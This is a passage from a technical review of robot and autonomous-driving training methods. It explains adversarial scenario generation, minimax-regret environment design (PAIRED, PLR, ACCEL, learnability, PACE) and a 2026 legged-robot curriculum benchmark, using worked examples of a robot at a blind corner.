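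ADV-0 estimates the return *J* that the car would earn against each proposed path, and picks path *i* with probability proportional to

exp(−*J*ᵢ / τ)

If three paths would leave the car with returns of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5, then τ = 0.1 selects them 73%, 27% and 0.5% of the time. With τ = 5, all three are almost equally likely. ADV-0 also pairs up proposed paths and adjusts the predictor to maximise

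log σ(τ × [log *G*(*a*)/*G*₀(*a*) − log *G*(*b*)/*G*₀(*b*)])

where *a* is the path that leaves the car with the lower return and *b* the other. *G* is the probability that the current predictor gives a path, *G*₀ is the probability from the original one, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The update makes harmful paths more likely, while the comparison with *G*₀ discourages the predictor from leaving realistic traffic far behind.

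This adversary's objective is to lower the car's own reward. Shi and colleagues tried the same approach on a walking robot, and it failed. It probably works here because a collision greatly reduces the car's reward and the adversary can only choose among plausible vehicle paths. The adversary also found failures other than crashes, such as cars stalling at junctions.

The researchers trained policies with six learning algorithms and tested them in recorded traffic and against four kinds of attack. The average crash rate was 32.0% for policies trained on recorded traffic, 27.9% for CAT and 24.0% for ADV-0. ADV-0's policies crashed less often than CAT's even against CAT's own attacks (27.1% compared with 31.3%), so they had not just learned to handle the adversary they trained against. In dangerous scenes taken from real recordings, with other vehicles that reacted to the car, ADV-0's policies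 had a near miss in 63% of scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for training on recorded traffic. All these tests were in simulation.

### A pedestrian behind a parked car

The driving version of the blind corner is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. Recordings may contain no such event, so *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng et al., 2026) inserts the vehicle and the pedestrian into rebuilt street scenes. Each dangerous scene has a paired control with the same parked vehicle and no pedestrian. In both, a rule-based expert shows the correct behaviour by slowing to 4 m/s before the parked vehicle and braking if someone appears.

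If the pedestrian's path is *d* seconds away at that speed, the expert reacts after half a second and stops 1 m short, the braking it needs is

braking = 8 / (4*d* − 3) m/s²

The scenes range from *d* = 2.0, which needs gentle braking of 1.6 m/s², to *d* = 1.1, which needs 5.7 m/s². In the hardest scenes, the pedestrian appears 4.4 m ahead. A car approaching at 8 m/s would cover 4 m of that before it began to brake, so only a car that has already slowed down can stop in time.

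After each round of training, the researchers measure the failure rate in four ranges of *d* and generate new scenes for each range in proportion to its rate, counting any rate below 5% as 5%. If the failure rates were 80%, 40%, 20% and 2%, the ranges would receive 55%, 28%, 14% and 3% of the next 400 scenes. Ordinary driving makes up 80% of the training data.

In the first tests, each model planned a path from images along the expert's route. After five rounds, the share of collision-free plans rose from 26% to 58% for the VLA model AutoVLA and from 39% to 77% for another, ReCogDrive. Most of the improvement came from slowing down before the parked vehicle. AutoVLA did so in 58% of plans, up from 10%, but it braked noticeably for the pedestrian in only 12% of scenes, up from 9%. The models therefore learned caution more than skill, by copying an expert that slows for every parked vehicle.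 The study counts braking as unnecessary only when a model drives at least 1 m/s slower than that expert.

Updating the allocation each round also helped. With equal amounts of training, ReCogDrive reached 75% collision-free plans, compared with 72% when the allocation was fixed after the first round and about 69% when new scenes were spread evenly or at random. Without the paired controls, it reached 94%, but mostly by braking indiscriminately. In scenes without a pedestrian, it planned to cover only 22% of the expert's distance, compared with 67% when trained with the controls.

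Better plans did not always lead to better driving. The training raised AutoVLA's rate of hitting the pedestrian from 36% to 75% when the model controlled the simulated car. The researchers then used DAgger to train each model on its own simulated driving, with corrections from the expert. AutoVLA's collision rate fell to 12%, and ReCogDrive's fell to 5%.

Luo and colleagues also trained the models to stop and give way at stop signs. AutoVLA learned to stop before the line in 90% of cases when training began from the original model, but in only 60% when it began from the version already trained on pedestrians. After this training, the pedestrian-trained version kept almost all of its earlier gain, with 57% collision-free plans, down from 58%. A policy that learns many hazards one after another may therefore need more training for each.

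### Whether the worst cases make the best practice

In *Lamarck's Driving School*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a common objection to CAT and related methods, that searching for collisions may fill training with extreme scenes that do little to improve driving as a whole. They trained policies on ten different mixtures of scenes instead of choosing scenes by danger. They kept the policies that drove best, varied those policies' mixtures and repeated the process for 12 generations. They then condensed the successful mixtures into a fixed six-stage schedule that moves through dense traffic and unfamiliar road layouts and ends with calm, well-spaced traffic.

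| Training | Overall score | Collisions, Waymo scenes | Collisions, nuScenes scenes | Left the road, nuScenes scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 78.6 | 18.2% | 22.2% | 9.4% |
| CAT | 80.1 | 16.2% | 20.0% | 10.6% |
| Six-stage schedule | 82.7 | 13.2% | 21.9% | 5.3% |

The results support a weaker version of the objection. CAT did slightly better overall than recorded traffic, so practising attacks did no overall harm, but the schedule did better than both. On the nuScenes scenes, CAT had the fewest collisions, and the schedule gained mainly by keeping the car on the road. The schedule also had an advantage in the overall score because the search had selected it for that score. Finding the schedule took 3 million training steps, ten times as many as training one policy with it.

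The researchers also compared three policies in one scene after a single generation. The one trained on the densest traffic, with the smallest gaps, pulled into a narrow gap and crashed, while the one trained on the smoothest traffic slowed early and got through. A policy trained in dense traffic may learn to treat narrow gaps as normal, but Ye and colleagues acknowledge that one scene can't establish the cause.

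ADV-0 provides more direct evidence. Its policies were worse when τ was close to zero, so that the adversary almost always chose the worst path, than when τ was 0.1. The researchers suggest that such an adversary overwhelms the car early in training. Policies were also worse at τ = 5, where the method was close to domain randomisation.

CAT's benefit has been smaller in other teams' hands. Three studies measured crashes in recorded traffic with the same simulator and the same source of recordings:

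| Study | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 19.9% | 13.4% | 32% |
| *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* | 20.9% | 18.3% | 12% |
| Ye and colleagues | 18.2% | 16.2% | 11% |

The later teams were promoting rival methods, and their learning algorithms or training times differed from the original's. All three found a reduction, but a new user should probably expect one closer to a tenth than a third.

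### Evidence from real vehicles

Few of these methods have been used outside simulation. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to improve driving policies after their initial training, lists limited testing on real vehicles among the field's main difficulties.

Luo and colleagues tested ReCogDrive in a full-size car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five trials. The version trained on planned paths passed safely in four, mainly because it was travelling at 2.9 m/s instead of 4.0 m/s when the dummy appeared. With five trials each, the difference could be due to chance. The version that had also practised driving in simulation had the fewest collisions in simulation, but on the track it passed safely in only two trials and encountered the dummy at 4.4 m/s. The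 researchers suspect that its extra training focused too much on the first half-second of each plan.

The main evidence from public roads is a 200 km test of the production system in *World Engine*. Li and colleagues drove an AITO M9 on motorways and city streets in Shanghai, twice by day and once by night, and the safety driver never had to take over. By the 3/*N* rule, 200 km without a takeover is compatible with a rate as high as one every 67 km, so the test can't show that the training made the car safer. In *World Modeling for Physical AI*, the blogger kashyap7x describes rebuilding recorded scenes and altering the traffic in them, for training or evaluation, as an established practice in deployed driving systems. This suggests companies find the practice useful, but it doesn't show how many collisions it prevents.

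### What carries over to robots

CAT can distinguish plausible attacks from absurd ones because its predictor was trained on large collections of recorded traffic. Without such records, a team training robots has to define by hand which attacks are plausible, and it was the rule-based attacks that made the driving policy too conservative.

Traffic rules help to decide which failures the policy should have avoided. If a car runs a red light and hits the vehicle under test, the tester can discard the scene. Homes have no right-of-way rules, and a robot there should expect a child to run into its path. Roads also have only a few kinds of moving actor, and touching any of them is a failure. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so checking whether outlines overlap doesn't distinguish failure from success.

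The training loop depends less on roads, so robot engineers can also generate more of the scenes that a policy still fails, pair each hazard with a harmless copy, and mix in ordinary data. Luo and colleagues outline a version for grasping but have not yet tried it. Objects would appear on a table at varying places and times, a remote operator would act as the expert, and the tests would count unnecessary stops as well as successful grasps. A delivery robot at a blind corner would be an easier first case, because a slow approach is simple to demonstrate and the control scene is the same corner with nobody behind it.

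## Choosing training scenarios by regret

An adversary that looks only for bad outcomes can fill training with scenarios that no policy could handle. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots, such as a two-legged walker, against a second neural network that pushed on chosen parts of the body. The adversary's reward at every step was the negative of the robot's. Training alternated between the two:

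1. Keep the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy against it for several updates.
2. Keep the policy fixed and train the adversary for several updates.
3. Repeat.

The method treats differences between the simulator and the real world as extra forces. A slippery floor changes the force on a foot, so a robot that withstands pushes should also cope better with unfamiliar floors. In tests, policies trained with an adversary coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained without one. Under ordinary conditions, adversarial training raised the best policy's score on two of the five tasks, lowered it slightly on two and left it unchanged on one.

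Engineers have to choose how strong to make the adversary. Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably strong one can always stop the robot from doing its task. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) points out that the adversary can also learn faster than the robot, which makes training unstable. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) let such an adversary match the full strength of a simulated hopping robot, and the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

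### Regret at the blind corner

Suppose the robot at the blind corner has three policies: go fast, go slowly, or refuse, which means waiting before the corner until the run times out after 60 seconds. The robot still loses 1 point per second and 1,000 points for a collision. The adversary can choose an empty corridor, a person 0.6 m ahead, or a runaway cart that hits the robot whichever policy the robot follows. The table gives the return for each combination, with the regret in brackets.

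| Scenario | Fast | Slow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | −2 (0) | −6 (4) | −60 (58) |
| Person at 0.6 m | −1,002 (996) | −6 (0) | −60 (54) |
| Unavoidable collision | −1,002 (0) | −1,006 (4) | −1,060 (58) |
| Lowest return | −1,002 | −1,006 | −1,060 |
| Largest regret | 996 | 4 | 58 |

An adversary that minimises return can always choose the unavoidable collision, because no other scenario gives any of the three policies a lower return. The robot does best there by hurrying, which saves 4 seconds before the cart hits it. Training for the best worst-case return therefore teaches the robot to hurry.

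Regret removes this incentive because it compares the policy with what was possible:

regret = best possible return in the scenario − the policy's return in it

In the unavoidable collision, the fast policy has zero regret because no policy could have done better. The minimax-regret policy is the one with the smallest maximum regret across all scenarios. Here that is the slow policy, whose maximum regret is 4.

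Dennis and colleagues named the wider approach unsupervised environment design (UED). Engineers specify which scenario parameters may vary, and an automatic process chooses the values the policy trains on. Dennis and colleagues link the main ways of choosing scenarios to older rules for deciding when probabilities are unknown. Domain randomisation treats all scenarios as equally likely, training against an adversary that minimises return follows Abraham Wald's rule of maximising the worst outcome, and minimax regret comes from Leonard Savage.

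They also prove that minimax regret avoids unnecessary failures when two conditions hold. Every return must count as either a success or a failure, and the gap between the worst success and the best failure must be larger than the spread within each group. Under these conditions, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, the minimax-regret policy does too. The blind corner meets both conditions if avoiding a collision counts as success. Successes range from −2 to −60 and failures from −1,002 to −1,060, so the gap is 942 and each spread is 58.

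Minimax regret does not depend on how often each scenario occurs. At the natural rate of one person in 10,000 passes, the fast policy has the better average return, but minimax regret selects the slow one, as it would if the person appeared once in a billion passes.

The adversary must still choose how often the person appears during training. At a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing only its own behaviour, the person appears on 1 pass in 250, the break-even rate for slowing down, and the robot goes slowly on 99.6% of passes. If the person appeared more often, the robot would always slow down, and the adversary would then create more regret by showing an empty corridor.

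### Hazards the robot can't see

Another scenario replaces the unavoidable collision with a stream of carts crossing the junction. The carts hit any robot that enters at either speed but miss one that waits.

| | Fast | Slow | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return with carts crossing | −1,002 | −1,006 | −60 |
| Regret with carts crossing | 942 | 946 | 0 |
| Largest regret over all three scenarios | 996 | 946 | 58 |

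Minimax regret now selects the policy of refusing to round the corner. This follows from the same guarantee as before, because refusing is the only policy that avoids a collision in all three scenarios. The one scenario the engineers added, however rare it is in reality, was enough to make the robot stop rounding the corner altogether instead of slowing down.

The robot can't see around the corner, so all three scenarios look the same when it has to decide, and it needs a single policy for all of them. A mirror at the corner would let it pick the best policy for each scenario and have no regret. Without the mirror, even the best single policy leaves some regret, which is called irreducible.

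*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where the robot learns which environment it faces shortly before the run but can choose only from a few prepared policies. Across the test problems, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, often to near zero. At the corner, having both the slow and the refusing policy would cut the largest regret from 58 to 4. The paper also proves that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when policies use no memory or randomness, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

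Irreducible regret also wastes practice. If the robot at the corner may choose at random, its best strategy is to refuse on about 94% of passes, which leaves an average regret of about 55 in each of the three scenarios. Suppose it also takes 42 seconds to get round a chair in an open corridor, when 2 seconds would be enough. The regret there is 40, and practice could remove it. But regret is higher at the corner, so the adversary keeps showing the corner and never the chair.

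Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. Their remedy plays the game in rounds:

1. Train with a regret-maximising adversary until the regret stops falling.
2. Set aside the scenarios it used, and fix the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise in them.
3. Start a new adversary on the remaining scenarios, and train the policy only in situations that step 2 did not fix.
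4. Repeat until an adversary has used every scenario.

The result is still a minimax-regret policy, and no round can raise the largest regret among the scenarios not yet used. In the example, the second round would let the robot practise getting round the chair.

The problem appeared in a game with 64 levers, only one of them correct. The adversary could either show or hide the answer, and hiding it made the rewards and penalties ten times larger. Under ordinary regret-based training, the policy practised almost entirely with the answer hidden, where guessing succeeds about once in 64 attempts. It also failed when it could see the answer. The policy trained in rounds guessed equally well when the answer was hidden, and always chose correctly when it was visible.

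This refinement leaves the robot just as cautious at the blind corner, because the first round fixes its behaviour there. Making it less cautious would take better sensors, a narrower list of scenarios, or a correction for the natural odds like the one in SAMPLR. The algorithm also has to work out whether a situation could have arisen in an earlier round, which may be impractical for a robot with cameras. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to produce irreducible regret, and note that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They say this is partly because existing methods measure regret imprecisely.

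### PAIRED

Calculating regret requires the best possible return in each scenario, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second policy called the antagonist. Their algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), trains three neural networks together:

1. The adversary creates a scenario, for example by placing walls and a goal in a maze.
2. The robot's policy and the antagonist each run in it several times.
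3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the average return of the robot's policy.
4. The robot's policy learns to lower this estimate, while the antagonist and the adversary learn to raise it.

An impossible scenario scores zero because both policies fail. When the reward favours speed, easy scenarios score higher at first, so the adversary starts with them. For example, if the reward falls by one point per second and the robot's policy fails in two scenarios with the same return, a scenario the antagonist completes in 10 seconds scores 20 points more than one it completes in 30. As the robot's policy masters the easy scenarios, their regret disappears and the adversary has to create harder ones.

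If training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist have jointly found their best response, the robot's policy is a minimax-regret policy. But training networks against each other may never reach one, and the accuracy of the regret estimate depends on how well the antagonist performs. If both policies always rush the blind corner, the estimate for a person at 0.6 m is zero, although the true regret is 996. Once the antagonist slows down in one of its runs, the estimate rises to 996. PAIRED therefore depends on the antagonist learning the cautious behaviour before the robot does.

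The adversary can also exploit accidental differences between the two policies. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) observed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that, in a simulated racing game, the adversary often made simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing scenarios

*Prioritized Level Replay* (PLR; Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) generates scenarios at random and returns to the ones that seem most useful, so it needs neither an antagonist nor a trained adversary. Before each run, it decides at random whether to draw a new scenario or replay an old one. After the run, it updates the scenario's score.

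The score depends on the value function, a network that many reinforcement-learning methods already train to predict the return still to come. PLR averages the size of the prediction errors over the run. Errors should be small in scenarios the robot has mastered and in those where it reliably fails, and largest at the limit of its abilities, where outcomes are changing. The probability of replaying scenario *i* is

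*P*(*i*) = (1 − ρ) × *P*_score(*i*) + ρ × *P*_stale(*i*)

where *P*_score depends on the scenario's rank by score and *P*_stale on how long ago the robot last practised it. In a simple version, *P*_score is proportional to 1/rank, so three scenarios get 55%, 27% and 18%. Suppose the robot last practised them 10, 20 and 70 runs ago, which makes *P*_stale 10%, 20% and 70%. With ρ = 0.1, the final probabilities are 50%, 27% and 23%. The second term matters because scores go out of date as the policy changes.

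Original PLR has no guarantee about regret. To obtain one, the 2021 study replaced the score with estimates of regret and changed what the policy learns from. In its version, robust PLR, the policy trains only on replayed scenarios, and the algorithm uses new random ones just to calculate their scores. The researchers prove that if a share *r* of training takes place in random scenarios, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium can exceed the best achievable by up to

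2 × *r* × (highest possible return − lowest possible return)

Returns in the first corner table range from −2 to −1,060. Training on random scenarios half the time gives a bound of 1,058, which is larger than any regret in the table and so guarantees nothing. When *r* is zero, the excess disappears. The guarantee still depends on training reaching equilibrium and on the replayed scenarios maximising regret. Robust PLR also uses more simulation for the same amount of training, because the policy doesn't learn from the scoring runs.

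Replay can only select from what random generation happens to produce, and hard scenarios become difficult to find that way when there are many parameters. ACCEL, the method that Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) present in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, creates new scenarios by editing promising old ones:

1. Replay a scenario with high estimated regret and train on it.
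2. Make a few small changes, such as adding or removing an obstacle.
3. Run the policy in the edited scenario without training, and estimate its regret.
4. Store the edited scenario if the estimate is high enough.

In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms and turned them into complicated mazes through repeated edits. The method assumes that similar scenarios have similar regret. For the fast robot at the corner, this holds when an edit moves the person from 0.6 m to 0.7 m ahead, because the regret stays at 996. But the robot needs 1.05 m to stop, so under the no-contact rule, a single edit that moves the person from 1.1 m to 1.0 m raises the regret from 0 to 996. Editing can therefore produce many variants of a known collision, but the regret of safe scenarios does not indicate that a collision is close. A graded danger score, such as the miss distance, would help there.

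### Estimating regret without the best policy

Robust PLR and ACCEL use one of two regret estimates, both based on the value function. Positive value loss counts only the moments when the run turns out better than predicted:

positive value loss = average over steps of max(0, outcome − prediction)

Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) uses the highest return the robot has ever had in that scenario:

MaxMC = average over steps of (highest return so far − prediction)

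The next table gives these scores for a robot that always goes fast. The value function is assumed to predict −2.1, the average for the fast approach at the natural rate. For simplicity, each score is calculated once, at the start of the run.

| Measure | Empty corridor | Person at 0.6 m | Unavoidable collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 996 | 0 |
| Size of the prediction error (original PLR) | 0.1 | 999.9 | 999.9 |
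| Positive value loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.1 | −999.9 | −999.9 |

Both regret estimates rank the empty corridor highest, although it is the scenario the robot already handles perfectly. The original PLR score does reflect the person's presence but can't distinguish an avoidable collision from an unavoidable one. Even if the robot had once gone slowly and avoided the person, MaxMC would rise only to −3.9.

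Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found a similar pattern in a simulated wheeled robot that navigates by laser scanner. They took 2,500 scenarios, spread evenly across success rates from 0% to 100%, and calculated both regret estimates, MaxMC and positive value loss, for each. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate and did not correlate with how much the robot could still learn. Positive value loss correlated weakly with how much it could still learn, but was so noisy that it also selected scenarios the robot had mastered. With both methods, much of the training therefore went to problems the robot had already solved. Selecting by regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate the true regret, so the problem lies in the estimates.

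The researchers suspect that the value function is inaccurate because the robot sees so little of its surroundings. At the corner, the prediction is −2.1 whether or not a person is waiting. One remedy is to give the value function information that the policy doesn't have, since only the policy has to run on the real robot. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) does this in a benchmark for simulated four-legged robots, where the value function receives information about the terrain but the policy doesn't. If a person is waiting at the corner, a value function given that information would predict −1,002. After one earlier slow run, MaxMC would then be −6 − (−1,002) = 996, which equals the true regret.

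### Choosing scenarios by learnability

Rutherford and colleagues stop estimating regret and look for scenarios that the robot solves some of the time. If *p* is its success rate in a scenario, then

learnability = *p* × (1 − *p*)

Q-DIG uses the same formula to select instructions. *p* is the chance that a run gives the robot a success to learn from, and 1 − *p* is how much the robot could still improve. Earlier work showed that picking the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step in two simple learning settings.

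Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, repeats the following steps, shown here with its default settings:

1. Run the current policy in 5,000 random scenarios and measure its success rate in each.
2. Store the 1,000 scenarios with the highest learnability.
3. Carry out 50 rounds of training, with half the scenarios from the store and half newly generated.
4. Empty the store and start again.

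Measuring success rates takes many extra runs, although these are quick on a simulator that runs thousands of scenarios in parallel.

Learnability won't select a rare hazard that the robot has never avoided. A robot that always rushes the corner never avoids the person at 0.6 m, so *p* and the score are both zero, although the true regret is 996. If the robot starts to slow down in 1% of runs, the score rises to about 0.01, and it reaches 0.25 when the robot slows down in half of them. The method can therefore reinforce caution that already exists. However, it treats all failures alike, so dropping a cup counts as much as hitting a person.

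The hazard also has to appear among the random scenarios. If the engineers draw 5,000 scenarios at the natural rate of one person in 10,000 passes, there is only a 39% chance that any of them contains the person. The engineers should make the person more common when generating scenarios, or start from failures that a targeted search has found.

### Scores proposed in 2026

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, argue that positive value loss looks in the wrong direction, because hard scenarios usually turn out worse than predicted. Their score, Maximised Negative Advantage, measures how far a run fell short of its most promising moment. For a whole run, it is

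score = highest value of (reward so far + predicted remaining reward) − actual return

The full method also compares shorter stretches of the run and averages the results. For the fast robot, the whole-run version gives 0 in the empty corridor and 999.9 with the person at 0.6 m, close to the true regret of 996. But it also gives 999.9 for the unavoidable collision, because the value function didn't predict that collision either.

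To avoid selecting impossible scenarios, the score is set to zero wherever the robot has never succeeded. This removes the unavoidable collision, but also the avoidable one if the robot has always gone too fast to avoid it. Engineers could get round this by checking separately whether another policy, such as a slow rule-based one, can handle the scenario.

The same team also designed an adversary that adds each part of the scenario just before the robot sees it, so the adversary gets feedback on its choices throughout the run. PAIRED's adversary builds the whole maze first and gets a single score at the end, which makes it hard to learn which walls affected the score.

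PACE (Parameter Change Environment Design) doesn't need a regret estimate. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a scenario by how much the policy's parameters change when it trains there. Let *J* be the policy's average return in the scenario, θ its parameters, and α the step size. For a small update,

improvement ≈ ∇*J* · (θ_new − θ_old)

If the update follows the gradient, then θ_new − θ_old = α∇*J*, and the expression becomes

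improvement ≈ ‖θ_new − θ_old‖² / α

For example, with a gradient of (3, 4) and a step size of 0.1, the parameters change by (0.3, 0.4). The squared length of that change is 0.25, and dividing it by the step size gives a predicted improvement of 2.5.

PACE runs the policy in a new scenario, makes a trial update, records the score and discards the update. The scenario enters the store if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one there, and the policy then trains on stored scenarios much as in robust PLR. Scoring a scenario doesn't require predicting the return or doing extra runs to measure improvement.

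Yuan and colleagues present the derivation as motivation rather than an exact description of training, since real updates don't follow a single exact gradient. A gradient estimated from one run also contains random error, and squaring the length of the update counts that error as improvement. An unavoidable collision at the corner could cause a large update and earn a high score even though the robot can learn nothing useful from it.

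On 12 hand-designed mazes, PACE had a solve rate of 96.4%, averaged over the middle half of the results, compared with 80.8% for PLR, the next best method. The comparison also included domain randomisation, robust PLR and ACCEL, but not Sampling for Learnability, which also selects scenarios by how much the policy can still learn.

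## How regret-based training has performed

Researchers have compared regret-based methods mostly in mazes, racing games and a two-dimensional walking task. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues published a benchmark on five simulated four-legged robots. They trained each robot five times with each of fourteen curricula, for a total of 350 runs.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

Eight numbers describe the ground in each scenario, including its slope, the height of its steps and the width of its gaps. A difficulty setting *d* shrinks these features towards flat ground:

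ground at difficulty *d* = flat ground + *d* × (full features − flat ground)

A step that is 4 cm high at full difficulty is 1 cm high at *d* = 0.25. The policy can't see the ground. A run succeeds if the robot never falls and gets a set distance from its starting point before time runs out.

All the curricula trained the same kind of policy for the same number of steps. The researchers then tested each robot on random ground at *d* = 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on held-out terrain with regular features such as stairs, trenches and waves. In each of the 20 resulting comparisons, the top group was the curriculum with the best average and any others that were not significantly worse.

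The hand-designed terrain curriculum that engineers already use for legged robots, which doesn't estimate regret, made the top group most often, in 13 of the 20 comparisons. It sets each piece of ground to one of 11 difficulty levels, raising the level by one when at least half the robots there succeed and lowering it by one when they cover less than half the commanded distance on average. ACCEL, which edits scenarios with high estimated regret, made the top group 11 times. Domain randomisation over the full range never made it. PAIRED, which estimates regret with a second policy, made it once, on the robot Spot, where all fourteen curricula scored within 3.8 percentage points of one another.

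These counts are a rough guide, because erratic results are hard to distinguish statistically from the best ones. On a robot called W01-TEK, one variant of PAIRED qualified for the top group with an average success rate of only 70%, because its five repeats varied so widely. Domain randomisation on easy ground did not qualify, although it averaged 90% with little variation.

### What an easy start explains

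ACCEL begins with nearly flat ground, so its advantage over domain randomisation could come from the easy start or from the way it selects scenarios. Gilewicz and colleagues separated the two by adding versions of domain randomisation that use only easy ground (*d* = 0.1) or a random mixture of difficulties. These are the success rates for the Unitree Go1 robot:

| Curriculum | Random ground, *d* = 0.25 | Held-out terrain | Random ground, full difficulty |
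|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation, full difficulty | 34.9% | 30.2% | 3.9% |
| Domain randomisation, easy ground | 61.6% | 38.6% | 13.2% |
| Domain randomisation, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 15.8% |
| Hand-designed terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 19.1% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 8.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 16.0% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 4.1% |

On the easier random ground, an easy start is enough to explain ACCEL's advantage, since domain randomisation on easy ground did better than ACCEL. Its 61.6% is also close to the maximum of about 70%, because some test commands make the robot turn and keep it from getting far enough even if it follows them perfectly.

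Selecting scenarios seems to matter more on the held-out terrain. ACCEL beat full-difficulty domain randomisation there by 14.9 points, while mixing difficulties at random beat it by 12.3. On another robot, the Go2, random mixing gained only about half as much as ACCEL.

The last column shows that the robot learns little from ground that is too hard. The policy trained with full-difficulty domain randomisation had practised on this kind of ground but solved only 3.9% of it, while a policy that had never practised above a tenth of full difficulty solved 13.2%. A robot that falls almost at once probably gets little useful experience. Success on the Go1 was still rising when training ended, so more training might narrow the gap.

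Robust PLR gives a cleaner test of selection by estimated regret, because it draws its scenarios from the same full range as domain randomisation. Selection raised success at *d* = 0.25 by 11 points on the Go1 and 13 on the Barkour robot, but did not raise it significantly on the other three.

PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation on the Go1's easier ground, although it used about twice as much simulation. One variant kept PAIRED's regret estimate but, like ACCEL, took its scenarios from a store of edited ones. It reached only 33.3% success on the Go1, so PAIRED's estimate appears to be less useful than ACCEL's for choosing scenarios on this robot. On W01-TEK, switching to stored scenarios raised PAIRED's success from 81.7% to 89.2%, which suggests that the network creating the scenarios was the main problem there.

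### Picking hard scenarios from noisy scores

The benchmark also reports CVaR, here the average success rate on the worst quarter of the random scenarios. This figure can come out too low when each scenario is run only a few times. Suppose a robot has a true success rate of 50% in every scenario and is tested four times in each. By chance, 1 scenario in 16 will show no successes and another 4 in 16 will show exactly one. The measured worst quarter is drawn from these scenarios and averages 19%, although every scenario is equally hard.

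Gilewicz and colleagues correct for this by running every scenario in two batches of four. They use one batch to find the worst quarter of scenarios and the other to measure the success rate on them, then swap the batches and average the two results. In a simulated check with a true success rate of 50%, this method gave 49%.

With the correction, the curricula that did best on the worst quarter were also among the best on average for every robot except Spot, so their high averages did not come from sacrificing performance on hard ground. The worst quarter is still a far milder test than a hazard that occurs once in 10,000 runs.

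The correction applies only to testing. A training method that stores the highest-scoring scenarios also tends to store some whose scores were high by chance. Robust PLR and ACCEL update a scenario's score each time they replay it, which should fix many of these errors, but only after the robot has practiced on the misjudged scenarios.

### Curricula based on progress and predicted failure

Two other methods from 2026 choose a legged robot's practice without estimating regret. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, favour tasks on which the robot is improving. After each stage of training, they calculate

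progress = average reward in this stage − average reward in the previous stage

and choose each task with probability proportional to exp(progress/β). With β = 0.1, three tasks whose average reward changed by +0.2, 0 and −0.1 would get 84%, 11% and 4% of the practice.

Li and colleagues defined 600 tasks by combining walking speeds, turning speeds, terrain types and terrain difficulties. Their policy succeeded in about 80% of them after 1,500 rounds of training. Most of the other curricula they tried had not reached that level after 3,000 rounds. On a real ANYmal D robot, a version of the policy walked at up to 3.0 m/s on flat ground and 2.5 m/s on stairs, slopes and gravel. They believe this is the fastest this robot has moved on rough terrain.

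Choosing scenarios by measured progress can neglect rare hazards. A robot that hits the person at the blind corner every time shows zero progress there, just as it does in an empty corridor it has mastered, so it gets no extra practice at the corner.

In *Trajectory-Level Automatic Curriculum Learning for Legged Locomotion on Unstructured Terrain*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose routes across a map of platforms and blocks:

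1. Run the current policy on random routes, and record whether it completes each segment.
2. Train a neural network to predict the chance of failure on a segment from the shape of the ground, the previous segment and the angle of the turn between them.
3. Move the points along new routes until the predicted chance of failure on each segment is close to a chosen moderate value.
4. Train on these routes, then repeat.

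Like selection by learnability, this method favours scenarios that the robot sometimes fails. But its network predicts failure from the map, so it can compare many routes without running them. As the robot improved, the chosen routes moved from flat ground towards the tallest platforms.

Liu and colleagues report a success rate 56.3% higher than with random routes. Compared with a hand-designed curriculum, success was 18.5% higher on the hardest terrain and up to 39.74% higher when the robot approached obstacles from varied directions. They then trained a second policy, which used a depth camera, to copy the first, and ran it on a real Unitree Go2 robot.

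### How these tests treat a slow robot

All three robot studies count both falls and slowness as failures. In the benchmark, a robot given the slowest test speed must end up at least 83% of the commanded distance from its starting point. Li and colleagues require the errors in walking and turning speed to stay below 30%. On the routes that Liu and colleagues chose, the robot fails a segment if it takes longer than the segment's length divided by the set speed, plus a small allowance.

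These rules make sense for measuring how well a robot walks, but a robot that paused before a hazard could fail all three tests without falling. None of the studies measures harm to people. Ovinnikov and colleagues count leg collisions, which comes closer to measuring harm, but their curriculum selects scenarios by predicted danger, not regret.

### A goal that works until the scenario changes

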